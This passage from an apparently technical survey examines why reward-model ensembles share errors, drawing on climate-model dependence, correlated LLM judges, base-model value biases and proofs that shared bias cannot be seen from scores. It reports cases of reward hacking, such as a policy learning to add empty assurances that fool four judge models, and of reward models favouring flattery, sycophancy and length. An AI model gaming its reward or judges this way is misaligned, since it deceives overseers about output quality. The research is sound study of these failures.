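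These family sizes affect the results. When every run counts equally, average climate sensitivity rises by 0.47°C between CMIP5 and CMIP6. When Kuma and colleagues instead gave the oldest ancestors equal weight and divided that weight at each branch of the family tree, the rise shrank to 0.06°C. Much of the apparent change may therefore reflect which families submitted more models. For some other quantities, though, the weighting widened the gap between the two generations.

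Climate models with shared ancestry also produce similar output. In *Climate model genealogy*, Masson and Knutti (2011) grouped models by how their simulated temperature or rainfall varied over space and time. Models from the same institution were close together, as were successive versions of one model and models that used versions of the same atmospheric component. A second *Climate model genealogy* paper, covering the CMIP5 models, found that most had strong ties to their predecessors and that some also shared code and ideas with other models.

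However, neither shared code nor similar output proves that models share mistakes. Many climate models use the same equations for the motion of fluids, and this is desirable. Similar output can come from shared code or from two teams approaching the truth separately. Abramowitz and colleagues describe two models whose results are close enough to look like near-duplicates, but the observations lie between them.

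Comparing the models' errors avoids part of this problem. An error is a difference between a model's output and the observations, so models can't share an error merely because they are right. But this comparison requires trustworthy observations, which for reward models means trustworthy evidence of what people prefer.

### Counting effective members

Suppose an ensemble has $J$ members, and member $j$ makes an error $e_j$. Assume that the errors average zero, that they all have the same variance $v$, and that the average correlation between two members' errors is $r$. The variance of the average error contains $J$ variances and $J(J-1)$ covariances:

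$$\mathrm{Var}\!\left(\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} e_j\right) = \frac{Jv + J(J-1)\,r v}{J^2} = \frac{v}{J}\,\big[1+(J-1)\,r\big].$$

With independent members, $r$ is zero and the variance is $v/J$. The effective number of members is the number of independent members whose average would be as accurate as that of the dependent ones. Setting $v/J_{\text{eff}}$ equal to the expression above gives

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\,r}.$$

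Ten members with an average error correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to $10/5.5$, or about 1.8, independent members. If each member's typical error is one point, averaging all ten reduces it to 0.74 points, compared with 0.32 for ten independent members. As $J$ grows, the effective number approaches $1/r$, so at a correlation of 0.5 no ensemble can be equivalent to more than two independent members.

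| Average error correlation | 5 members | 10 members | 100 members | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The formula comes from survey sampling, where the statistician Leslie Kish used it to account for similar answers from people in the same neighbourhood. It requires the correlation between the members' errors, which a developer can't calculate from their scores alone.

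The correlation between models' errors also depends on what the errors are measured against. Abramowitz and colleagues explain that independent climate models should have uncorrelated errors if a perfect model could match the observations exactly. Annan and Hargreaves propose instead that the truth behaves like one more draw from the same population as the models. Each model's error would then be the difference between its own draw and the truth. Because the truth is the same in every error, any two models' errors would have a correlation of 0.5, even if the models had nothing else in common.

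Preference data can create a more extreme version of the same effect. Suppose 70% of people prefer one of the outputs in every test pair, and the test records a single person's choice for each pair. Two perfect reward models would both pick the majority's favourite every time, and the test would mark them both wrong on the same 30% of pairs. Their errors would have a correlation of 1, so the formula would count them as one member. To find out whether reward models share mistakes, a developer has to compare their predictions with the choices of many people on each pair.

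Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, made what they believed was the first explicit estimate of this kind for climate models. They compared 24 CMIP3 models with observations of 35 quantities, such as rainfall, cloud cover and wind, and mapped each model's errors. They then removed the error pattern the models shared from each map. After this, the 24 models counted as about nine independent models by one method and seven and a half by another. With the shared pattern left in, the second method gave only three or four.

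That method gives a higher effective number than Kish's formula. If all pairs of errors have the same correlation $r$, it gives $J/(1+(J-1)r^2)$, so ten members with a correlation of 0.5 count as 3.1 instead of 1.8. It measures how varied the error patterns are, whereas Kish's formula measures how much averaging helps. An estimate of the average's accuracy should keep the error common to all members, because averaging doesn't remove it.

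Pennell and Reichler also tested whether closely related models explained their result. They dropped six models that had a near duplicate in the ensemble, and the effective number rose by less than 10%. Most of the similarity was shared across the whole ensemble, so even a careful check for duplicates would not have found it.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

Language models from different companies also have much in common, though outsiders usually can't inspect their code or training data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong options at random. For a second set of 349 models, tested mostly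 on ten-option questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

Models from the same company agreed more on their wrong answers, and so did more accurate models. In the first collection, two models of average accuracy from different companies would be expected to give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both got wrong, compared with about 74% for two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average. Some of this may be due to the questions. If the answer key is wrong, accurate models will be marked wrong together for giving the right answer. Accurate models may also fail mainly on questions with one very plausible wrong option, but that would be a real problem for an ensemble, because all its members would choose it.

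Models with different names and from different companies may not be independent. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

This measure doesn't work for preferences between two outputs, because two models that both choose the wrong output necessarily agree. Instead, we can record a 1 for each mistake and a 0 for each correct answer, and calculate the correlation between two models' records. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) did this for nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, which largely avoids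 the problem of relying on one person's choice.

The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to $9/(1+8\times 0.39)$, or about 2.2, independent judges. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that number above 2.6. All nine gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 questions, and that answer was wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent judges with the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02% of the questions they all agreed on. Treating a unanimous verdict as nearly certain would therefore have been badly overconfident.

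The judges' errors might be correlated because some questions are hard for everyone. Kohli tested this by shuffling each judge's errors among questions on which people had disagreed to a similar degree. The average correlation fell to 0.06, so the difficulty reflected in human disagreement explains little of the original correlation. Some questions may still be hard for the judges for reasons that don't affect people. Kohli also calculated that ten randomly chosen human answers to each question were equivalent to about four to six independent answers across three datasets. People's errors are therefore correlated too, but much less than the judges' errors were.

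Reducing the correlation between judges would help more than adding judges. The first five judges already provided 90% of the effective number of all nine. Halving the correlation to 0.20 would raise the effective number for nine judges from 2.2 to 3.5, which no number of judges could reach at the original correlation.

Kohli's results don't show an easy way to do that. Judges from the same family had an average correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for judges from different families. Each of the three most similar pairs combined judges from two different companies, and the most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a correlation of 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

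Choosing the most accurate models can reduce the effective number of members. When Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each family, the seven that remained had an effective number of 1.9, compared with 2.1 for seven typical members of the panel. Abramowitz and colleagues report a similar result in climate science, where the average of a subset chosen only for performance could be less accurate than the average of a random subset. The most accurate models are often good at the same things, so their remaining mistakes overlap.

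Model family mattered more in *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 configurations of language-model judges to check the labels of products sold online. The correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. A judge from a new family therefore added more to the panel than a new prompt for a family already on it. The table compares the results, including those from a further test in which Kohli's judges chose the better of two outputs on RewardBench.

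| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, relations between sentences | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Kohli, RewardBench | 9 | 0.44 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| *SynthAVE*, product labels | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 | 2.8 |

A panel with a low effective number of members can still be useful. The panel in *SynthAVE* outperformed each of its judges. Kohli's panel did not on RewardBench, where the majority vote was right 92.7% of the time and the best judge 95.5%. But a developer can identify the best judge only by testing all of them against known answers. Without those answers, a panel may be the safer choice.

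### From judges to reward models

The RewardBench result is the most relevant one for reward models because it involves choosing between two outputs. However, Kohli's judges were general-purpose models, not trained reward models. Members of a reward model ensemble usually start from one pretrained network and train on the same comparisons, so their errors are probably more strongly correlated than the judges' errors. Ten heads on a frozen network could easily have an error correlation of 0.9, which would make them equivalent to 1.1 independent members.

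Reward models might also do better, because training can correct a mistake that general-purpose judges share. If the judges all underrate short answers, for example, a dataset in which people often prefer short answers could teach reward models not to. Reward models also give scores, which unlike votes show how strongly a model prefers one output, and errors in scores may be correlated differently from errors in votes. The figure of two effective votes is therefore a reason to measure dependence in a reward model ensemble, but it isn't an estimate of that dependence.

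The figures are also specific to the models and data. Language models have become much more accurate since GPT-4o. If the pattern Kim and colleagues found continues, newer models' remaining mistakes will be more alike, but a developer would have to check this for the models in question.

A developer could estimate $r$ from a few hundred pairs of outputs like those the ensemble will have to judge. They could ask perhaps twenty people about each pair, subtract the share who chose output 1 from each member's predicted probability, and calculate the correlations between the members' errors. All members share the sampling error in the human responses, which raises the correlation slightly, so the developer should ask more people per pair if the members' own errors are small. Like a calibration test, this check can miss problems with heavily optimised outputs unless some of the pairs include such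 outputs.

### What reward models inherit from their base models

An important source of dependence between reward models is the language model they start from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten public reward models that ranked highly on RewardBench. The ten, which include the uncertainty-aware model of Lou and colleagues described earlier, came from five developers but started from only two families of language models. Six started from Meta's Llama 3 and four from Google's Gemma 2.

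Christian and colleagues had the reward models score a list of possible answers to 54 variants of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The answers came from a dictionary compiled by psychologists for two broad kinds of value. "Agency" covers individual goals, with words like freedom, success and ability, and "communion" covers relationships, with words like love, family and friendship.

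The reward models based on Llama ranked agency words higher than those based on Gemma did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing ever, as it should if the scores reflect a consistent leaning. The effect sizes were medium. The differences also appeared at the top of the rankings, which matters most when a language model is optimized for high scores. The ten highest-scoring words included, on average, five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma models, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama models.

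The underlying language models already had these leanings before reward model training. Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that these models gave to different answers, pairing every Llama 3 model of up to 70 billion parameters with every Gemma 2 model. In all 21 pairings, the Llama model leaned more towards "Freedom" and the Gemma model more towards "Love". The gap was generally wider for larger models.

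The ten public models differed in other ways too, so the team also trained its own from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using identical comparisons and settings. On a dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start and narrowed over roughly the first third of training, then stopped narrowing but never closed.

They repeated the training with between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from another dataset. More data narrowed the difference between Llama and Gemma, but it took about 100,000 comparisons or more to overcome most of it. Reward models that started from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 leaned towards communion even more than the Gemma ones, and they still differed from both the Llama and Gemma ones after 106,000 comparisons. On the 77,000-comparison dataset, Qwen's gap didn't narrow at all during training.

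Christian and colleagues also examined public reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. A clear gap remained between the models built on Llama and those built on Gemma. This may be partly due to the training method, which is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text and could also preserve its leanings.

One-word answers are very different from the outputs that reward models usually score. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found similar patterns in somewhat longer answers, but it is still unclear how much the leanings matter when a reward model compares, say, two pieces of careers advice. Calling either leaning an error would also require knowing what people prefer. The experiments do show that reward models trained on the same human choices can reward different things because of what happened before that training.

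The members of an ensemble may agree because they share a base model. Ten reward models that start from the same Gemma network may all rank love above freedom, with little spread in their scores, although a Llama network trained on the same comparisons might have ranked them the other way round. Eisenstein and colleagues varied the pretraining seed partly to avoid this dependence, but repeating one company's pretraining recipe with a new seed would probably not remove a leaning that appears across all of that company's models.

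Mixing base models makes such leanings visible. If a Llama member and a Gemma member disagree after training on the same comparisons, those comparisons did not determine the answer. For Llama and Gemma, the disagreement behaved much like estimation uncertainty, since more comparisons reduced it. For Qwen, it looked more like underspecification, at least with the amounts of data Christian and colleagues tried.

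The size of the spread is much harder to interpret. Suppose one Llama member ranks freedom first and one Gemma member ranks love first. If the developer adds a Qwen member, love may win by two votes to one. The extra vote reflects a third company's pretraining and gives the developer no new evidence about what people value. Similarly, the ten public models would give Llama's leaning six votes and Gemma's four because their developers happened to build six of them on Llama and four on Gemma.

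Giving each family an equal vote, as Kuma and colleagues did for climate models, would prevent the larger family from dominating, but it wouldn't turn the votes into probabilities. Climate model families are at least separate attempts to describe the same atmosphere, whereas Meta, Google and Alibaba weren't trying to estimate how much people value freedom and love when they chose their pretraining data.

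## Errors that every member shares

Mixing base models reveals a bias only when the models are biased in different directions. Afrin and Shihab worked out how errors shared by all members affect the spread and average of the scores. They also proved that, without further assumptions, no calculation on the scores alone can detect these errors.

### Splitting the error in two

Suppose $J$ members score an output of true quality $q$, and the developer has already removed any constant offsets. Member $j$'s score is

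$$r_j = q + c + u_j,$$

where $c$ is the shared error and $u_j$ is the member's individual error. Both vary from one output to the next. If every member overrates lists, for example, $c$ is high for answers that contain lists and low for the rest. Assume that $c$ and all the $u_j$ are independent of one another, that the $u_j$ have equal variance, and that all of them average zero over the outputs the language model might produce for a prompt.

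The mean score is $\bar r = q + c + \bar u$, where $\bar u$ is the average individual error. Subtracting it from member $j$'s score gives

$$r_j - \bar r = u_j - \bar u.$$

The shared error has cancelled, along with the true quality. The spread depends only on these differences, so it is the same whether $c$ is zero or enormous. The error of the mean is $\bar r - q = c + \bar u$, which contains all of $c$. In expectation,

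$$\mathbb{E}[\text{spread}] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u), \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\bar r - q) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}.$$

The spread here is the variance of the members' scores with $J$ as the divisor. With $J-1$ as the divisor, its expected value would be $\mathrm{Var}(u)$.

The table works this out for two ensembles of five members.

| | Ensemble A | Ensemble B |
|---|---|---|
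| Variance of the shared error | 0 | 4 |
| Variance of each individual error | 1 | 0.1 |
| Expected spread | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| Variance of the mean's error | 0.20 | 4.02 |

B's mean is typically off by two points and A's by less than half a point, but a developer who relied on the spread would trust B more. Adding members would widen the gap between their errors. With 100 members each, the variance of the mean's error would be 0.01 for A and 4.001 for B.

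*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) assumes that reward models are right on average over training runs, so that $c$ is zero. Under this assumption, it proves that the true quality of a language model optimised for the average of $n$ reward models approaches the best achievable as $n$ grows, with the gap shrinking in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The paper leaves systematic bias to future work. If $c$ is not zero, adding reward models leads to the language model that is best for $q + c$.

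The difference between that language model and the best one for $q$ depends on the KL penalty $\lambda$ in the usual training objective. The optimal language model multiplies each output's original probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\lambda}$. If every member overrates one of two equally good outputs by a point, optimal training multiplies the odds of that output against the other by $e^{1/\lambda}$, which is 2.7 when $\lambda$ is 1 and about 22,000 when $\lambda$ is 0.1.

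### Why the scores cannot reveal it

The spread is only one statistic, and a developer might hope that some cleverer one would reveal shared error. Afrin and Shihab rule this out in a few lines. Write $e_j$ for member $j$'s whole error, so that $r_j = q + e_j$. Take any function $h$ of the prompt and output, add it to the true quality, and subtract it from every member's error:

$$q' = q + h, \qquad e_j' = e_j - h, \qquad q' + e_j' = q + e_j = r_j.$$

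Every score is unchanged, and so is anything calculated from the scores, but the shared error has changed by $h$, which could be anything.

Suppose every member scores an answer one point higher when it contains a list. The members are right if people value lists that much, but they all overrate answers with lists by a point if people don't care about lists. The scores are identical in both cases, on every prompt and for any number of members.

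A developer can get around this limit by making assumptions about the errors. Afrin and Shihab cite a method called CARE, which treats judges' scores as a mixture of hidden quality and hidden confounding factors, and can separate the two if its assumptions about them hold. Without such assumptions, the developer needs evidence about quality from outside the ensemble.

### What an external check adds

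An exact external check, such as the known answer to a sum, gives $q$ directly. Subtracting it from the mean score leaves $c + \bar u$, so the developer can see how wrong the mean is. But most checks contain errors of their own. Suppose a check gives $q + \eta$, where $\eta$ is independent noise with variance $\tau^2$. Subtracting the check from member $j$'s score gives

$$r_j - (q + \eta) = c + u_j - \eta.$$

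The noise now appears in every member's apparent error, just as $c$ does. If the noise has a variance of 1, ensemble A will seem to have a shared error with a variance of 1, although it has none.

A second check with independent noise solves this problem. The developer subtracts each check from the mean score and multiplies the two results. Over many outputs, the average product is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(c+\bar u-\eta_1)(c+\bar u-\eta_2)\big] = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J},$$

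because every product that includes a noise term averages zero. Afrin and Shihab tried this on 200,000 simulated errors whose true variance was 0.625. With one check, the estimate rose from 0.87 to 1.63 as the variance of the noise rose from 0.25 to 1. With two checks it stayed at about 0.62.

Independence is hard to get in practice. If the check is another reward model that also overrates lists, $\eta$ contains some of the same error as $c$. Subtracting the check then removes part of the error the developer was trying to measure, which makes the ensemble look better than it is. Afrin and Shihab therefore recommend checks that work in different ways, such as an exact verifier and a separate judge.

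Two reward models from different families may not be enough to check an ensemble. Afrin and Shihab compared two such checks, one built on Llama and the other on Mistral. The rank correlation between their scores was 0.42 on answers to school mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended to rank answers in opposite orders. The estimated loss from using the ensemble's choice instead of the best available answer was 4.0 points by one check and 7.3 by the other. Open-ended prompts are where developers most need a measure of what people value, and these two checks could not provide one.

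### How search magnifies the error

Suppose a developer uses the mean score for best-of-$n$ selection among $K$ candidates. If the mean's error follows a bell curve with variance $v$, the chance that it exceeds $t$ for a given candidate is at most $e^{-t^2/2v}$. The chance that it does so for any of the $K$ candidates is at most $K$ times as large, which becomes small once $t$ is well above $\sqrt{2v\log K}$. With a similar argument, Afrin and Shihab prove that the average amount by which the ensemble overrates the selected candidate is at most

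$$\sqrt{2v\log K}.$$

For 32 candidates, this is 1.2 points for ensemble A and 5.3 for ensemble B. Both figures grow slowly with $K$, rising by a factor of only 1.4 when the number of candidates is squared to 1,024. But the shared error sets a minimum for $v$ that adding members can't lower.

The formula gives an upper limit, and the actual overrating is usually smaller, because the selected candidate is seldom the most overrated one. In simulations with 50,000 prompts for each setting, the overrating never averaged more than 56% of the limit. Afrin and Shihab also prove that, on average, the selected candidate is worse than the best one by at most twice the limit, and the simulated loss never exceeded 12% of that figure. But both results assume that the errors keep the same distribution throughout the search. Reinforcement learning can break this assumption by moving the language model towards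 outputs where the reward models are less reliable.

Afrin and Shihab also tested real reward models, three from the DeBERTa family and one each from Gemma and Mistral. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 320 problems from GSM8K, a set of school math problems with known answers. On the 120 problems kept for the final test, the answer with the highest mean score across all five reward models was correct 10% of the time, although the 32 answers included a correct one for 37% of the problems. The mean was 2.8 percentage points better than the average single member, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. No other tested way of combining scores, including taking the minimum and penalizing disagreement, was reliably better than the mean.

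Another audit used two language models and measured quality with a separate Llama reward model. Going from one member to a panel of four reduced the overrating of selected outputs by 33% for one language model and 46% for the other, but reduced the loss of quality by only 10% and 16%. An ensemble can therefore score its selected outputs more accurately without choosing much better ones. The audit tested only one panel of each size, so the results could partly depend on which reward models were in each. Stronger language models could also give different results, since these were tiny and the one tested on GSM8K got only 3% of its answers right.

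Afrin and Shihab derive a guarantee that the ensemble's error stays below some limit. It doesn't assume bell curves and needs only two suitable checks and scores on a bounded scale. In a test on 80 pairs of answers from GSM8K, the typical estimate of the error variance was 0.017, but the allowance for having so few pairs added about 0.61. For all 855 combinations of panel, scoring rule and number of candidates, the guaranteed limit was no lower than the largest error the scale allowed. Reducing the allowance to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs. One of the checks on GSM8K is exact and almost free, but if every check were a careful human judgment, the cost would be prohibitive.

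### The experiment that found shared errors

Eisenstein and colleagues had already found shared errors in 2023, using the 25 reward models per task and size described earlier. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, continuing a conversation as a helpful assistant, and summarising news stories without adding unsupported claims. They built ensembles of five from each set of 25. Members of a "fine-tuning ensemble" shared one pretrained network and differed only in their fine-tuning seeds, while each member of a "pretraining ensemble" came from its own pretraining run.

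The first experiment measured how much error a shared pretraining run causes. Each three-billion-parameter reward model chose the best of 64 summaries of a Reddit post, and the other reward models scored its choices. A summary chosen at random scored 0.67 on average. The chosen summaries averaged 2.88 from the model that chose them, 2.63 from other models with the same pretraining run, and 2.35 from models with different runs. Compared with models from different runs, the choosing model overestimated its summaries by 0.53, and models from the same run shared about half of that overestimate.

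Which errors are shared therefore depends on the ensemble. The members of a fine-tuning ensemble all start from the same pretraining run, so they share its mistakes, and those mistakes don't add to their spread. In a pretraining ensemble, each member has its own pretraining run, so a mistake from one run adds to the spread and averaging reduces it. Even the 2.35 may be too high, because all the reward models were trained on the same comparisons.

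Eisenstein and colleagues measured the benefit of ensembles using a larger T5 reward model as the judge. The ensembles used their members' mean score to choose among 64 summaries or 32 replies. The table gives the share of prompts on which the judge rated the selected output higher than an ordinary output from the same language model.

| Task and size of each reward model | Single model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
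|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, 220 million parameters | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Reddit summaries, 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Reddit summaries, 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Assistant replies, 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Assistant replies, 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Assistant replies, 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

Pretraining and fine-tuning ensembles both helped every time, and the pretraining ensembles helped more. On summaries, they improved on a single model by roughly two or more times as much as the fine-tuning ensembles did. Larger reward models helped too. On summaries, a single model with 770 million parameters did better than a pretraining ensemble of five models with 220 million each.

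Reinforcement learning optimises the scores more strongly than choosing among 64 outputs does. On the summarisation task with the smallest reward models, weakening the KL penalty from 0.1 to 0.01 lowered the judge's average score from −0.40 to −1.78 when a single reward model supplied the reward. With a pretraining ensemble, the score fell from −0.37 to −0.82, so the ensemble reduced the overoptimisation but didn't prevent it. Pretraining ensembles of the larger reward models showed no such fall.

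The T5 judge, however, had trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles, so it was not an independent check. Eisenstein and colleagues also asked PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not seen those comparisons, to choose between outputs. PaLM 2 also preferred the ensembles' outputs to those of single models. But after reinforcement learning, its choices showed more overoptimisation than the T5 judge's scores did, which is consistent with the T5 judge sharing some of the ensembles' errors.

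Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for changes in the outputs that every member had encouraged. They found five.

| Task | What happened during reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Assistant replies | The share written as lists rose to about 50%, from about 8% in the preference data |
| Reddit summaries | Their length doubled |
| Reddit summaries | The longest passage copied from the post doubled in length |
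| News summaries | They became much shorter |
| News summaries | They left out more of the numbers |

In each case the pretraining ensemble changed the language model in the same direction as its members did separately. Reinforcement learning took these changes far beyond anything in the human data. People had preferred only slightly longer Reddit summaries and slightly more copying. Lists were equally common among the preferred and rejected replies, so the data gave no obvious reason to favour them. According to the researchers, optimisation takes the outputs far from the training data, where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong way.

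These changes show that the members shared preferences, but not that each preference was a mistake. People may in fact want half of all replies to be lists. Finding out requires asking them, because counting lists can't settle the question and neither can the scores, for the reason Afrin and Shihab give.

### Biases in newer reward models

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied two reward models built on Gemma and two built on Llama, all trained on the set of about 77,000 comparisons that Christian and colleagues also used. A language model rewrote answers to add a single feature, such as length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness or flattery, while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Three people then judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

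The reward models disagreed with the majority of the judges on 39.4% of the pairs overall. For vagueness and jargon the figure was above 50%, which is worse than chance. For lists it was only about 15%, because people liked them too. The growth of lists in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment may therefore have been partly what people wanted, although people who like a list in a single answer don't necessarily want lists half the time.

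Bharadwaj and colleagues also looked for the source of these preferences in a sample of 2,500 training comparisons. When only one of the two answers used jargon, people had chosen the one with jargon 54.4% of the time. When only one used list formatting, they had chosen the one with lists 65.5% of the time. Preferences this small may be enough for a reward model to treat the feature as a sign of quality. Across the rewritten pairs, having more of a feature correlated on average at 0.36 with the reward models' choices and at −0.12 with people's.

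Errors from the comparisons are a particular problem for ensembles because the members normally all train on the same comparisons. Mixing Gemma and Llama would reveal their different leanings towards love and freedom, but both would still learn to reward jargon. The published figures are averages over the four models, so they don't show how often all four were wrong about the same pair.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports separate results for four leading reward models and an older one based on DeBERTa. All five shared some errors. For example, each preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer introduced with "I'm not entirely sure". When the correct answer began with this phrase, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. The members of an ensemble built from these five would therefore agree in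 penalising expressions of uncertainty.

Other errors were only partly shared. Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model could answer correctly and added a user's wrong suggestion to the prompt. All five reward models then sometimes favoured the wrong answer, but their error rates ranged from 24% to 63%, so they must often have disagreed. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) measured the same tendency by scoring 64 answers that went along with a user's misconception and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, public reward models gave the agreeing answers the higher average score.

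The models made opposite errors about length. The older model was biased towards long answers, while several of the newer ones penalised them so much that they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the bias towards length, and had apparently overcorrected. In an ensemble of old and new models, these errors would partly cancel and would show up in the spread of scores. But three of the four newer models came from the same developer and training procedure, so the members of an ensemble of those three could easily share the error.

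Developers can correct some of these biases once they know about them. Fein and colleagues compared a network's internal features for hedged and direct answers and removed the direction in which they differed. This reduced the penalty for expressing doubt, and similar corrections reduced the biases about length and the order of answer options. Average accuracy on a standard benchmark hardly changed. The method failed for agreement with users, because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones or caused other problems. *BiasReducer* (2026) also edits the final layer of a trained reward model, and reports average gains of 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points on three benchmarks across five models.

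Such corrections are consistent with the limit that Afrin and Shihab proved, because Fein and colleagues had an external check in knowing which answers were correct. They also had to guess in advance which biases to look for. Fixing one bias may not be enough, because biases can be connected. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes work by Beigi and colleagues in which a language model trained to exploit a reward model's bias toward either length or flattery also came to exploit the other bias.

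There is some evidence that scale reduces these shared errors. According to *WorldPM* (2025), reward models rely too much on style at first, but less so as the models and datasets grow. Their accuracy on pairs where people had chosen the shorter answer kept improving with more training. This suggests part of the shared error comes from too few comparisons. But the models' choices remained more closely related to style than people's choices were.

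### When four model families fail together

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested both an ensemble and an external check under heavy optimisation. They trained a small Qwen model on GSM8K without telling it the answers. After each attempt, a language model judged whether the solution was correct, and the probability it gave to "Yes" determined the reward. When the Qwen model judged its own work, its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but with much longer training it collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to repeat its final answer and add empty assurances that it was right.

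Rentschler and Roberts then used four judges from different families: the Qwen model itself, a Llama model, SmolLM3 and a Mistral model. The reward became smoother, but the same collapse followed. The Qwen model again found reasoning patterns that led most of the judges to accept wrong solutions. These judges were general-purpose models that hadn't been trained on human comparisons, so their tendency to favor confident assertions can't have come from a common preference dataset.

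Known answers worked much better than extra judges. When Rentschler and Roberts included the correct answer in the judge's instructions for 10% of the problems, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly. Presumably the empty phrases received little reward on those problems, which made using them less rewarding overall. It is encouraging that so few checks were enough. They also took much less work than collecting the 100,000 pairs that Afrin and Shihab's guarantee would need, because they only had to discourage the error during training, whereas a guarantee has to limit its size. However, arithmetic has answers that nobody disputes. Doing the same for career advice would require trustworthy judgments of a few hundred pieces of advice, and the language model might be able to detect which kinds of question the judgments covered.

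### What rising disagreement did catch

Defenders of ensembles can reply that disagreement did rise during optimisation, so a developer who tracked it would have had some warning. While a language model was learning to summarise Reddit posts, Eisenstein and colleagues collected five summaries per prompt every 2,000 training steps and compared how pairs of reward models ranked them. The rankings became less alike as training went on, especially when the KL penalty was weak. They were also less alike when the two reward models came from different pretraining runs than when they came from the same one. Disagreement also grew when a reward model chose among more candidates. A three-billion-parameter reward model scored its own choice 0.15 points higher than models from other pretraining runs did when it chose from two candidates, and 0.53 points higher when it chose from 64.

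In one example, one reward model in an ensemble gave a high score to an off-topic reply, and the other members corrected it. In another, every member gave a high score to a long-winded reply that didn't answer the question. The spread in scores would have flagged the off-topic reply but not the long-winded one.

The results also depend on which scores the search was trying to raise. In these tests, a single reward model chose the outputs or supplied the reward, and the others only scored the results. The search could therefore exploit that model's individual errors, which the others didn't share. If the shared and individual errors each have a variance of 1, the expected spread of five members is 0.8. It rises to 1.28 if the search finds an output for which the model that supplies the reward has an individual error of two points.

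Developers who have an ensemble usually optimise its mean instead, which makes a larger proportion of the selected error shared. With these variances, the shared proportion averages half for a single reward model. For the mean of five, it is $1/(1+0.2)$, or 83%, because averaging removes most of the individual errors. If the errors are normally distributed, the differences $u_j - \bar u$ are independent of the mean score, so selecting the highest mean leaves the expected spread at 0.8, whether the developer chooses among two candidates or 12,500.

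Real errors are less regular than this. Optimising the mean may still increase the spread if the search reaches unfamiliar outputs on which the members' individual errors are larger. That increase would be a useful sign that the ensemble is being used outside its training data, although it wouldn't show how wrong the mean is. But the spread may not rise if every member rewards the same simple trick. On the news task, all the reward models favoured summaries that contained very little information, and both kinds of ensemble did only slightly better than a single model.

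## Tests of whether disagreement predicts error

A developer could accept all of these objections and still find the spread useful. Weather forecasters can give a chance of rain without a theory of what their model runs sample, because they check their forecasts against the weather. Likewise, if the members of an ensemble disagree more about the outputs they get wrong, a developer can use the spread to tell which outputs need more care, whatever the ensemble samples.

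Many methods assume that disagreement predicts error. *UNIQ* (2026), which trains agents from recorded data, treats ensemble variance as a reliable proxy for epistemic uncertainty in regions the data don't cover. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) finds that identically trained heads disagree, and concludes that their disagreement reflects meaningful variance in learned preferences. But this finding doesn't show that the heads disagree most where they are wrong. Testing that requires some record of their errors.

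### Calibration and ranking

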